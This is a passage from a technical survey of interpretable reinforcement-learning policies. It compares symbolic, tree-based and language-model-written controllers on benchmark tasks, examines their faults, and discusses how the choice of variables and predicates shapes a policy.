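DiPRL uses the same mixture but makes it settle on one program before training ends. Hu and colleagues write the policy as

π(a | s) = Σ P(ζ)·π_ζ(a | s),  summed over all program paths ζ

A program path ζ is one way of expanding the language's rules, and P(ζ) is the product of the weights chosen along it. The factor π_ζ(a | s) combines the soft conditions on the path with the probability of action a at its end. In this language, depth alone determines a path, so a limit of six levels gives six paths.

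Deep symbolic policy rewards entropy to keep its writer exploring. DiPRL penalises the entropy of the weights, which measures how undecided the mixture is:

H = −Σ P(ζ)·log P(ζ)

With six paths, the entropy H of the mixture is at most log 6, or about 1.79. Training maximises the return minus a penalty α·(H − H_target), with the target set at a tenth of the maximum entropy. The factor α rises while the entropy is above the target and falls once it is below, so the penalty is weak at first and grows if the mixture stays spread over several paths.

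Low entropy limits the damage from hardening. Let p be the largest weight. The entropy is the average of −log P(ζ), and none of these values is below −log p, so H ≥ −log p. The weight m that hardening deletes is therefore

m = 1 − p ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

Let J be the discounted return, γ the discount factor, and Δ a limit on how much the expected return from any state can differ between the kept and the deleted paths. Then

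|J(hardened) − J(mixture)| ≤ Δ·m/(1 − γ) ≤ Δ·H/(1 − γ)

Suppose there are two paths with weights 0.6 and 0.4, γ is 0.99 and Δ is 5 points. Hardening deletes the path with weight 0.4 and can lose up to 5 × 0.4/0.01 = 200 points. The entropy is 0.673, which gives a looser limit of 337. If training has moved the weights to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is at most 5 points, and the entropy of 0.056 gives a limit of 28. The argument assumes only that little of the policy still depends on the deleted path, which doesn't have to be a bad one.

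The bound covers the choice between paths but not the replacement of soft conditions with hard ones. On the hurdles task, π-PRL's mixture had almost settled on one path, with entropy at 0.4% of the maximum, but its reward still fell from 250 to −849 after hardening.

Settling too early also does harm. In the door-and-key task, an agent in a grid world must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An entropy target of zero gave an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the usual target. With a weak fixed penalty, the mixture scored 0.94, but hardening it cut the score to 0.70.

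| Task | Neural policy (PPO) | VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −89.4 | −79.9 |
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| Door and key | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |

DiPRL did at least as well as π-PRL on all five tasks, though on the lander the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Copying a network with VIPER worked better than DiPRL on the acrobot and the mountain car. All these results are averages over only three training runs.

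The cart-pole program that Hu and colleagues print has a single condition. It pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0

and right otherwise. The sum has the form of the engineers' linear quadratic regulator. Even the less obvious sign, the one for the cart's position, is right. Most of DiPRL's cart-pole programs were longer, however, with an average depth of 4.67.

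Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL's language may limit its policies. The language has "if" and "else" but no loops or operators that refer to time, so if the best strategy needs them, DiPRL will learn a readable program that performs worse. Qiu and Zhu argue that loops matter less than they seem to, because the policy runs again at every time step and a repeated situation triggers the same branch. This handles repetition, but not cases where the right action depends on something the agent can no longer observe.

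### Trees that are hard from the start

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree without ever using a soft policy. Each test in the tree compares one variable with one threshold. The test stores a score and a threshold for every variable and uses the variable with the highest score. To choose a branch, the program computes σ(value − threshold) and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

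The gradient comes from the straight-through trick. If the angle is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, σ(0.2) is 0.55, which rounds to 1. The policy uses the 1 to choose the action, but the gradient uses the slope of σ at 0.2, about 0.25, as if there had been no rounding. Because the program already makes hard decisions during training, they don't need to be hardened afterward. However, the gradient is that of a slightly different, soft function, so a step that should raise the return may not.

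Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that gradient descent adjusts all the tests together, whereas standard tree algorithms choose them one at a time and can get stuck with a poor early choice. But training a tree this way is less stable than training a neural network, because a change at the top of the tree sends many states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects increasing amounts of experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network estimates future returns during training, but the final policy doesn't use it.

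Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees copied from a network and with soft trees, which blend the outputs of all their branches. Each tree or network trained for a million steps.

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 8 | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −72 |
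| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | −124 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −191 |

The fifth column shows the same loss from hardening that Hu and colleagues found, but with a different kind of policy and on much simpler tasks. Marton and colleagues average each score over "25 random trials", but these are five episodes for each of five trained policies, so only five training runs provide evidence of how reliably the method learns. On five navigation tasks in grid worlds, SYMPOL scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The neural policy did about as well on four of them but scored only 0.76 on the fifth, where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava.

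### Cost, size and reliability

All four methods have results for the lunar lander, although ESPL controls its engines continuously and the others only switch them on and off.

| Method | Training steps | Score | Size of the policy | Runs behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPL | 1 million | 284 | two equations, average length 16.5 | best of three |
| π-PRL | 4 million | 257 | average depth 4.3 | average of three |
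| DiPRL | 4 million | 260 | average depth 4.3 | average of three |
| SYMPOL | 1 million | −57 | 55 nodes | average of five |

The SYMPOL tree has the most parts and by far the lowest score. It trained for a quarter as many steps as π-PRL and DiPRL, but the form of its tests probably also lowered its score. A safe landing depends on combinations of variables, such as height and speed, which a tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate through a series of separate tests. Marton and colleagues write that such trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. Another tree method that Hu and colleagues tested, which uses weighted sums in its conditions, scored 258.

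Those sums make a program shorter but each line harder to read. A depth of 4.3 means three or four conditions, and each condition has a weight for all eight state variables, so an engineer has to read roughly 30 numbers. Each SYMPOL test is quick to understand, but there are many of them. Even its cart-pole trees averaged 39 nodes, for a task that *BASIL* solved with two conditions.

ESPL needs the least experience of the four methods, mainly because it stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, while the other three discard them after each update. Guo and colleagues also compared it directly with π-PRL on their eight tasks, and ESPL scored higher on six and lower only on the mountain car. But its published episode counts cover a single run. Guo and colleagues chose the strength of the pruning penalty from six values for each task and kept the best of three runs, so an engineer starting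 on a new task would probably need many times more episodes. Marton and colleagues likewise tried 60 settings per task, although a SYMPOL run takes less than 30 seconds on average.

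## Writing and improving policies with language models

The methods so far all search a language that engineers fix in advance, such as a library of operators or a template with "if" and "else". A large language model can write the controller in ordinary Python instead. Its training text includes a great deal of control code, so its first attempts are not random, but they are not reliable either. A language model wrote the cart-pole program in the first section that pushed the cart out from under the pole. Researchers therefore put the model in a loop:

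1. Engineers describe the task in words and supply a function header that lists the inputs and the permitted actions. They may add a starting program.
2. The model writes the function.
3. A simulator runs it for several episodes and computes a score.
4. The search adds the program to a small population and drops the worst one.
5. The search picks one or more programs, puts them into a new prompt with feedback on how they did, and asks for a better one. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

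The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. All the results of the search are in the stored programs and prompts, and the finished controller runs without the language model.

### Prompts in place of crossover and mutation

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, present a version of this loop called MLES. It keeps 16 programs, each with a one-sentence summary of its idea, and picks the better ones more often as parents. Four prompts do the work of the usual genetic operators:

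| Genetic programming | MLES prompt |
|---|---|
| New random program | Write a program of a totally different form from these two |
| Crossover | Find the idea these programs share and build a new one on it |
| Mutation of the structure | Study this picture of the program's run, find the weakness and repair it |
| Mutation of the constants | Study this picture and decide which parameters to change |

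A language model can use the names and comments in the code, so unlike ordinary crossover, it can move a complete rule or add a term for a stated reason. But it has to guess new constants, and each guess requires a query.

MLES uses pictures because a score shows that a landing failed but not how. For the lunar lander, it overlays semi-transparent frames of the descent into one image. For a car-racing game, it draws the car's route on a map of the track. In one example, a search that used only scores produced a policy that drove the car off the track on the last bend and then swerved back. The car still got the full score for covering the track, and only the map showed the problem.

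Hu, Tong and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback by running the repair prompt for two generations on five lander populations:

| Feedback in the repair prompt | Improvement in the best program |
|---|---|
| None beyond the usual text | 1.2% |
| Picture, with no request to describe it | 2.4% |
| Another model's description of the picture | 3.0% |
| List of coordinates | 3.6% |
| Picture, with a request to describe and analyse it | 4.4% |

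A plain list of coordinates gave about three quarters of the benefit of the best option.

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) nevertheless separates diagnosis from coding. In one call, the model examines the picture and lists the faults. In a second call, it writes the repair without receiving the picture. The method also stores useful snippets of code for later prompts. With the same model, REFLEX solved the acrobot, the pendulum and the lunar lander in a median of 13, 20 and 24 calls, compared with 41, 53 and 49 for MLES. Without the diagnosis, REFLEX needed 28, 46 and 43, so most of the saving came from that step. REFLEX's list of faults and causes may be more useful than the general description in the MLES test.

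### How MLES compares with neural policies

In the main experiment, MLES used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, for 2,000 queries per run. This corresponded to 10,000 episodes on the lander and 8,000 in the racing game, and the neural methods got the same number. The lander score combines the average reward R, the fuel use C and the share of successful landings S:

score = 0.6 × R/200 + 0.2 × (1 − C/100) + 0.2 × S

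The fuel term cannot fall below zero. The racing score is the percentage of the track covered. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the tests use ten new starts or tracks.

| Method | Lander, training | Lander, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Same search without pictures (EoH) | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
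| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |

MLES is comparable to the PPO agent in this comparison, but on the lander that agent had not reached PPO's usual level. The PPO agent in the DiPRL comparison averaged 283 points. If it lands nearly every time, it would score about 1.05 on the scale used here, without any credit for saving fuel. The racing result is more impressive because the program works from raw images and the queries cost only about 42 cents.

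Hu, Tong and colleagues credit much of the success to the pictures. When they removed both prompts that use them, the lander score fell to 0.629, the same as the starting program's. But those prompts were also the only ones that asked the model to repair or tune an existing program. EoH, which makes such requests without pictures, reached 1.053. Repair is therefore essential on the lander, and the pictures add a little. They matter more in the racing game, where the test score rose from 79 to 96.

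The MLES starting program for the lander is a finished human design. It has the same formulas, constants and comments as the controller that Gym includes for tests and demonstrations in its source file for the task, *lunar_lander.py*. This controller computes a target angle from the lander's horizontal position and speed, computes a target height from its distance to the pad, and fires an engine to reduce the larger error. The best evolved program keeps this design, changes most of the constants and adds 0.7 times the square of the vertical speed to the target height. The new term makes physical sense because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

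Without the starting program, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 on the lander after 2,000 queries, barely more than the unmodified Gym controller. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 on the lander without that program, and a full 100 in the racing game.

### More successes, but worse failures

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write controllers without a finished one to start from. It compares three prompting methods on the lunar lander. FunSearch gives the model a list of programs, ordered from worse to better, and asks it to continue the list. EoH uses separate prompts for exploring, combining and adjusting programs. EvoEngineer adds episode statistics, a list of the ways the program failed and hints about the task to the prompt.

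| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Episodes with at least 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO, a million steps | none | 214 | 60% |

The richer feedback clearly helped. Guo, Li and colleagues also conclude that the evolved program is more reliable on "safety-critical metrics", but the only such measure they report is in the last column. If the final test used ten episodes, as the scoring during the search did, the difference between 70% and 60% is one landing. The result for the longer run appears to come from a single program.

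The averages suggest that the neural PPO policy is safer than the evolved program. If successful episodes earn 250 points under both policies, the evolved program's remaining episodes must average about −105 points, which looks like crashes, since a crash subtracts 100 points. PPO's remaining episodes would average 160, which looks like landings that wasted fuel or missed the centre of the pad. Even if every success earned only 200 points, the evolved program's failures could average at most 12. A count of crashes would show which policy is safer.

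### Reading an evolved lander program

Guo, Li and colleagues print a simplified version of their best program, which has 59 lines in full. In paraphrase, it reads as follows, with heights and speeds in Gym's scaled units:

```
High (height above 0.6)
  1. falling faster than 1.0                → main engine
  2. leaning or turning left                → right engine
  3. leaning or turning right               → left engine

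Middle (height between 0.2 and 0.6)
  4. falling faster than 0.5                → main engine
  5. right of centre and drifting right     → right engine
  6. left of centre and drifting left       → left engine
  7. leaning left                           → right engine
  8. leaning right                          → left engine

Low (height below 0.2)
  9. falling faster than 0.2                → main engine
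 10. more than 0.1 right of centre          → right engine
 11. more than 0.1 left of centre           → left engine

Otherwise, fire nothing.
```

The first rule that applies decides the action. Rules 1, 4 and 9 brake the fall much as a pilot would, lowering the permitted speed from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the ground gets closer. Rules 2, 3, 7 and 8 keep the lander upright. Their signs are correct, because the "right engine" in Gym turns the lander clockwise, which counters a lean to the left.

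Rules 5, 6, 10 and 11 have the wrong signs. The comment beside rule 5 is "correct rightward drift", but when the lander is to the right of the pad and drifting further right, the rule fires the right engine. According to the physics in *lunar_lander.py*, that engine pushes the lander to the right, further from the pad. It also tips the lander to the right, so the main engine will push it that way too. Gym's own controller would fire the left engine for an upright lander in this situation.

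The program may still land fairly often because the lander starts above the pad, where braking and staying upright are often sufficient. Swapping the engines in these four rules and repeating the test would show how many of the failures come from this fault. An engineer who knows the simulator can find it in a few minutes and fix it by changing four numbers, but about 200 calls to the model did not remove it.

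### Agents that run their own experiments

In the studies above, a fixed procedure determines when to call the language model and what to show it. A coding agent is a language model that can also open files, run programs and decide what to try next.

The blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how the agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, improved a program for Breakout, a game in which a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks. The program got stuck at 387 points because the ball was looping without hitting any more bricks. The agent identified the loop from the video and a log of the last steps, then added a rule to hit the ball off-centre after a long time without reward. This raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and a correction for the last few bricks raised it to 864, the maximum. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long routes and rare rewards,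 the best program earned 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 moves.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested agents on 13 simulated fluid dynamics problems. In one, jets reduce the drag on a cylinder, and in another, heaters calm the convection in a layer of fluid. The main agent was Codex with GPT-5.5. It had the same number of simulation steps as the neural methods, including those spent on abandoned attempts. The rules prohibited neural networks, changes to the simulator, hidden variables and copies of the simulator for looking ahead.

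The agents' controllers beat the best of PPO, SAC and TD3 on eight problems, matched it on two and did worse on three. In a turbulent channel, the controller cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best neural policy. On the cylinder, the controller scored slightly below the best neural policy over the standard 80 steps. When the test continued to 400 steps, the controller and SAC remained stable, but PPO did not.

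One of the clearest controllers flattens waves in a liquid film with five jets. It measures the shape of the wave upstream, mainly its curvature, and waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time the wave takes to reach the jet. For a version with ten jets, the agent kept this formula and changed a few constants, including shortening the delay to 8 steps. The adapted controller overtook the best neural policy after about 500 episodes.

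Two of the 13 controllers don't use the sensors. One of them mixes a fluid by switching between two wall movements every 42 steps. This controller is easy to read, but it cannot respond if anything goes differently from the training runs.

The choice of model made a large difference. On seven of the problems, the average normalised score was 1.13 for GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5 cost about $12 per problem on average. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5 and Codex, supported the study.

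In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps on 16 standard tasks. Each agent had only 128 training episodes per task. A server then chose the version that did best on hidden validation cases and scored it on 32 more hidden cases.

| Agent's model | Bipedal walker | Car racing | Door and key | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 249 | 604 | 0.99 | 602 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16 | 602 | 0.98 | 452 |
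| MiniMax-M3 | −81 | 233 | 0 | 606 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −97 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Random actions | −101 | −30 | 0 | −292 |

Deep symbolic policy scored 312 on the bipedal walker but needed about 400,000 episodes. Reaching 249 with 128 episodes is remarkable, even though each figure comes from a single run. The half-cheetah results are weak compared with the 4,014 points scored by VIPER's large tree. The rules also allow planners and learned parameters, so a high-scoring program may not be short or readable.

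### Domain knowledge without a guarantee

Language models bring domain knowledge to the search. An engineer might choose the squared speed in the MLES lander program or the delay in the liquid-film controller, but random crossover would rarely find either. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of steel rolling, reports that the model tended to settle on the field's conventional strategies.

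Some of this knowledge comes from the engineers who write the prompts. The MLES prompt for the racing game includes the colours of the track and the grass and a warning against accelerating in sharp turns. Experts can contribute easily this way because they can write what they know in plain language. But a sentence in a prompt is even weaker than a soft constraint, because a program has no separate penalty for ignoring it, although its score may suffer as a result.

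The MLES cart-pole program shows how little this guarantees. Its main formula sensibly adds up the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity, all with the right signs, and the program pushes the cart right if the total is positive. The model then added a "safety override" for when the pole leans by more than 0.15 radians and is moving quickly. If the pole is falling further in the direction it leans, the override adds 30 to the total, which favors a push to the right even when the pole is falling left.

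This is correct when the pole falls to the right. But if the pole leans 0.16 radians to the left and is falling further left at 0.5 radians per second, the main formula gives about −13, which correctly pushes the cart left. The override changes this to about +17, so the cart moves right and the pole falls. A second override, meant to keep the cart away from the ends of the track, also has the wrong sign.

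The program still balanced the pole for all 500 steps from each of ten difficult starts, probably because it rarely or never reached the states where the overrides do harm. There was then no selection pressure to remove them, as with the useless conditions in *BASIL*'s rule lists, but they would fail in the emergencies they are meant for. Hu, Tong and colleagues nevertheless describe the program as more robust than its predecessor and better at handling edge cases.

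The comments can make such faults harder to notice. Hu, Tong and colleagues showed evolved programs to 20 computer science graduate students, who reported that they understood the code and found the comments particularly helpful. But a comment describes what a line is supposed to do, and in the lander program the comment describes the opposite of what the line does.

### Recall or discovery?

The lunar lander, the cart-pole and the half-cheetah are among the most common tasks in reinforcement learning, and solutions to them are widely available online. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the current version of the task, gives the command that runs the built-in controller. A language model that writes a good lander program may therefore be reproducing one from its training data.

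The older results don't look like simple copying. GPT-4o reversed the side engines, which the published controller has right, and GPT-4o-mini needed 2,000 queries to do about as well as that controller. Two of the four models also fell short on the door-and-key task, despite its familiarity. But a model can memorize the general form of a solution without its details, and newer models may have memorized more. The flow problems are less famous, but there is published research on them too. The turbulent-channel controller mainly opposes the fluid's motion towards or away from the wall, a technique that fluid dynamicists have studied since the 1990s.

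Hidden test cases, as in *EvoPolicyGym*, show whether a program has overfitted to its training episodes, but they cannot show whether the language model recalled a known solution, because a recalled solution works just as well on new starting positions.

A better test would change the task so that the remembered solution fails. In the lander task, researchers could renumber the engines, reverse an axis, replace the variable names with neutral labels and add a delay between each command and its effect. The altered task would still have good short policies and, apart from the delay, would be about as easy for neural methods to learn. If the language model's first program fails but the loop repairs it within a similar number of calls, the success comes from the feedback. If the loop succeeds only on the original version, much of its earlier performance came from memory. An invented machine with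 unfamiliar equations of motion would be an even harder test.

Another, simpler check for MLES would be to tune the dozen or so constants in Gym's lander controller with an ordinary numerical optimiser over the same 10,000 episodes. If the tuned controller also scores about 1.09 on the training starts, the language model contributed little beyond choosing constants. If it scores clearly lower, the changes to the formula, including the braking-distance term, were useful.

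## Choosing the variables and predicates a policy may use

Every method uses some domain knowledge, although Crochepierre and colleagues complain that most build little of it into the search. The knowledge enters when someone chooses the variables a policy may use, the operators that combine them, and any ready-made tests, such as "the path ahead is clear" for a robot in a maze. Searches for a cart-pole equation, for example, are given the pole's angle as a variable.

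Given the four state variables, the search described by Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found this cart-pole policy:

push = cart velocity + 2 × angle + 3 × angular velocity

Suppose the policy receives a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels instead. It now has 10,000 variables, and none of them means much alone, because the cart moves and the same pixel can show the pole, the cart or the background. Just to locate the tip of the pole, an equation could average the column numbers of the dark pixels near the top of the image:

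tip column = Σ (column × darkness) / Σ darkness

A strip of ten rows has 1,000 pixels, so an expression tree for this one quantity needs about 3,000 operators. The angle also requires the position of the pole's base, and the angular velocity requires a second image. No short equation over pixels can compute all of these. Some earlier methods added operators that process a whole image, such as the skewness of its pixel values. These methods produce shorter programs, but Zheng and colleagues find the programs hard to interpret.

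### Finding objects before searching for equations

The method of Zheng and colleagues, DiffSES, puts an object detector between the image and the equation:

1. Train a neural detector called SPACE on images from the game, without labels. It learns to separate moving objects from the background.
2. Keep the 16 most probable objects in each image and record the horizontal and vertical position and velocity of each. This gives 64 variables.
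3. Train a neural policy on the images to serve as the teacher.
4. Use genetic programming to fit one expression per action to 2,000 examples of the teacher's behaviour. The 12 operators include arithmetic, comparisons, powers and logarithms.
5. Put the expressions in control one action at a time, much like the anchoring in deep symbolic policy, and improve them by mutation and by gradient descent on the constants.

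In Pong, the expressions scored 20.2 out of a possible 21, compared with 19.7 for programs evolved with whole-image operators. In four other games, they scored higher than their teacher in two and lower in two.

Separating detection from control also helped when the images changed. A policy learned in Adventure Island 3 scored 3,250 points there and 1,950 in Adventure Island 2 without retraining. None of the neural policies trained on Adventure Island 3 scored more than 200 in Adventure Island 2.

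But the detector finds objects without naming them, so the equations contain variables such as X₀ and X₁, and someone has to work out which object each one stands for. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a branch of their Pong equation might compute where the ball will meet the paddle, but only as an example of what such a branch could mean.

### Adding relations between objects

Many decisions depend on relations, such as whether an enemy is close. A predicate is a named statement about objects that can be true or false, and logical rules combine predicates into conditions for an action. NUDGE, the method of Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, learns such rules from predicates that people supply:

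1. Experts list the predicates and write a function for each that computes its probability from the objects' properties. For "close by", the function uses the distance between two objects.
2. The search starts with very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds one condition at a time.
3. It scores each rule by how well its actions agree with those of a trained neural policy. It divides the score by how often the conditions hold, so that vague rules have no advantage, and keeps the best few.
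4. Each remaining rule gets a weight, which gradient descent adjusts to raise the return.

In GetOut, a game in which the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, the learned rules include:

```
0.57  jump      if an enemy is close by
0.29  go right  if the key is to the right and the agent has no key
0.32  go right  if the door is to the right and the agent has the key
```

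On three small games designed to require reasoning about relations, NUDGE did at least as well as a neural policy that also received the list of objects. It was also tested on two Atari games, where the program read the objects from the game's memory. NUDGE beat DQN on Asterix but scored 21.4 to DQN's 25.8 on Freeway. Experts supplied the set of rules as well as the predicates for both Atari games, so these scores show little about how well NUDGE can find rules by itself.

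A shared vocabulary makes some changes easy. In one game, the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. In a variation where colour decides which fish is dangerous, replacing "is bigger" with "has the same colour" adapted the policy without retraining. This worked because a definition of "same colour" was available. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE needs a language rich enough to approximate the neural policy.

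### Learning the predicates together with the rules

Neural DNF-MT, the method of Baugh and colleagues, can invent its own predicates. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns the observation into numbers between −1 (false) and 1 (true). A layer of soft "and" units combines them into conditions, and a layer of soft "or" units combines the conditions into actions. Each unit computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β),  with β = δ·(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

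The unit acts as an "and" when δ = 1 and as an "or" when δ = −1. For example, two inputs with weights of 6 give an "and" unit an offset β of 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 and the output is almost 1. If only one is true, the sum is −6 and the output is almost −1. In an "or" unit the offset is +6, so one true input is enough to make the output almost 1.

Training gradually raises δ from 0.1 to its full strength, because the units may fail to learn any rules if the logic is strict from the start. Afterwards, the program deletes connections that make no difference, sets the remaining weights to 6 or −6, and reads off the rules. Finally, it searches for the smallest set of raw observations that defines each invented predicate.

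Baugh and colleagues tested this in a corridor with three doors, where the agent sees only the nine grid cells in front of it. The agent learned to reach the end in 26 of 32 training runs, and 25 of those runs produced working logic programs. In the other successful run, rounding the weights made two actions true at once.

Baugh and colleagues then changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door, either from the cell in front of it or while standing on it. A conventional network trained on the original corridor failed at both versions. The researchers edited a few rules by hand and converted them back into network weights, and the new policies finished both versions in the fewest possible steps. The edits used invented predicates that did not appear in the original rules, so they were possible only because the encoder happened to have learned to distinguish the relevant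 situations.

### Borrowing the concepts of an industry

In factory scheduling, experts have already developed many of the variables and actions a policy can use. Each job is a series of operations that need particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. ProRL, the method in *Scheduling That Speaks*, takes five quantities from earlier research, such as the share of machines that are free. Its actions are five dispatching rules that factories already use, including "first in, first out" and "shortest next operation first". At each step, a program uses weighted sums of the quantities to select one of the rules, as in the example in the first section.

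The search starts with a random program, changes parts of it at random, and tunes the weights of each variant by Bayesian optimisation. It keeps the best program and repeats the process for up to 10,000 simulated schedules per scheduling problem. The vocabulary makes every program usable from the start, but it also limits programs to operations that at least one of the five rules would choose.

### When a variable is missing

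Another corridor task used by Baugh and colleagues shows how a missing variable can make a policy take more steps. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach the goal in cell 3, but the left and right commands are reversed in cell 1. If the policy can read the cell number, the method learns "go left in cell 1, otherwise go right", which takes three steps. If the policy can only sense adjacent walls, it can't distinguish cell 1 from cell 2, and the method learns to go left with a probability of 58% and right with 42% in both. This policy averages just over nine steps, and no policy without a memory can average fewer than nine.

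The information may also be present in an unhelpful form. In a taxi task, a single number encodes the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination:

state = ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

Moving down one row therefore changes the number by 100. Baugh and colleagues could not train their rules directly on this input, so they had to copy a neural policy. The processed policies still failed from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states.

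Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this problem into a way to choose a vocabulary. They start with a long list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the angle is above a certain threshold", and look for a short selection that keeps apart states with different consequences. Let ε be the largest difference in the value Q of any action between two states that the selected concepts cannot tell apart. The loss of return compared with the best policy is then at most

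2ε/(1 − γ)²

This guarantee is weak. If γ is 0.99 and each step earns up to one point, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.005. The guarantee is more useful as a reason to prefer one selection over another. The method also needs a trained neural policy to estimate Q, and people still have to write the original list.

### When a fact is false

A policy can be correct as written and still act on a false description of the scene, and reading its equations would not reveal the error. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in Circus Charlie, a game in which the player jumps through burning rings. Hiding unimportant objects from the policy had no effect. When they hid the important ones 30% of the time, the score fell from 7,690 to 4,200, and at 90% it fell to 900. In Adventure Island 3, they trained a new policy for each of several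 detectors. The policy trained with the best detector, which had an average precision of 85%, scored 3,250, while the one trained with a detector at 42% scored 1,091.

On the cart-pole, Raman and colleagues found that a vocabulary of two concepts limits the score to 38 out of 100. Concepts that are right only 85% of the time limit it to 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score was 77. Velocities were the hardest to recognise from images. As with copied policies, high average accuracy can mislead. Raman and colleagues prove that errors in a single state can make it indistinguishable from one with very different consequences, however accurate the concepts are on average.

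### When a name is misleading

In the corridor with three doors, one learned rule is "go forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of the view". An engineer would expect the rule to check whether the way ahead is clear. The two conditions coincide where it matters in this corridor, but the rule could fail in a wider one. Readers can see the fault because the program includes the predicate's definition. If someone had labelled the predicate "path clear" and hidden its definition, the rule would look sensible.

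*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) starts with named predicates and learns their meanings. A small network for each predicate computes its truth from the relative position of two objects. Learning the meanings is useful because "left of" differs between games. In Kangaroo, a player who is "left of the ladder" must also be on the same platform, while in Seaquest, an underwater game, height doesn't matter. Reward alone would not stop the networks from swapping "left" and "right", so training also pulls each learned definition towards one written by a language model.

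Some definitions still went wrong. In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" was sometimes true for a ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform whichever ladder it referred to, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues report that this typically happens when the pull towards the written definition is too weak.

Names chosen by people can mislead too. ProRL's "machine load balance" is the difference between the highest and lowest machine load, divided by the highest, so it is 0 when the loads are equal and rises as they become less equal. In the published program, this quantity has a weight of +0.79 in the condition for giving priority to the job with the most work remaining. Unbalanced loads therefore favour that choice, but a planner judging by the name would conclude that balanced loads do.

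### How much comes from the vocabulary

Shindo and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of predicate definitions alone. In simplified games without enemies, they kept the rule weights fixed and compared different definitions. The expert scores come from an earlier paper.

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o | 1,112 | 783 |
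| Claude | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned with guidance from Claude's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |
| Neural policy without rules | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the rules helped little without good predicate definitions. With definitions written by language models, the rules did about as well as the neural policy. Learning the definitions closed nearly all of the gap between these and the expert definitions, but people still supplied the list of predicates and the means of extracting objects, and a language model wrote the rules. In the full version of Kangaroo, the expert definitions led to 3.48 successful climbs per episode and the learned ones to 0.79, although the learned ones earned a higher return.

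Which concepts a policy uses also matters. Raman and colleagues trained small neural policies on a quarter of the available concepts. When the concepts were recognized perfectly, their selection method scored 159% higher on the cart-pole than the best of three simpler methods and 28% higher in a grid world, but it did worse on Pong.

ProRL allows the opposite comparison, between different ways of using the same vocabulary. The table shows, for three sets of standard problems, how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

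| How the five dispatching rules are used | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 50 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rule at each step | 27.9% | 20.3% | 12.6% |
| Best single rule for each problem | 17.7% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
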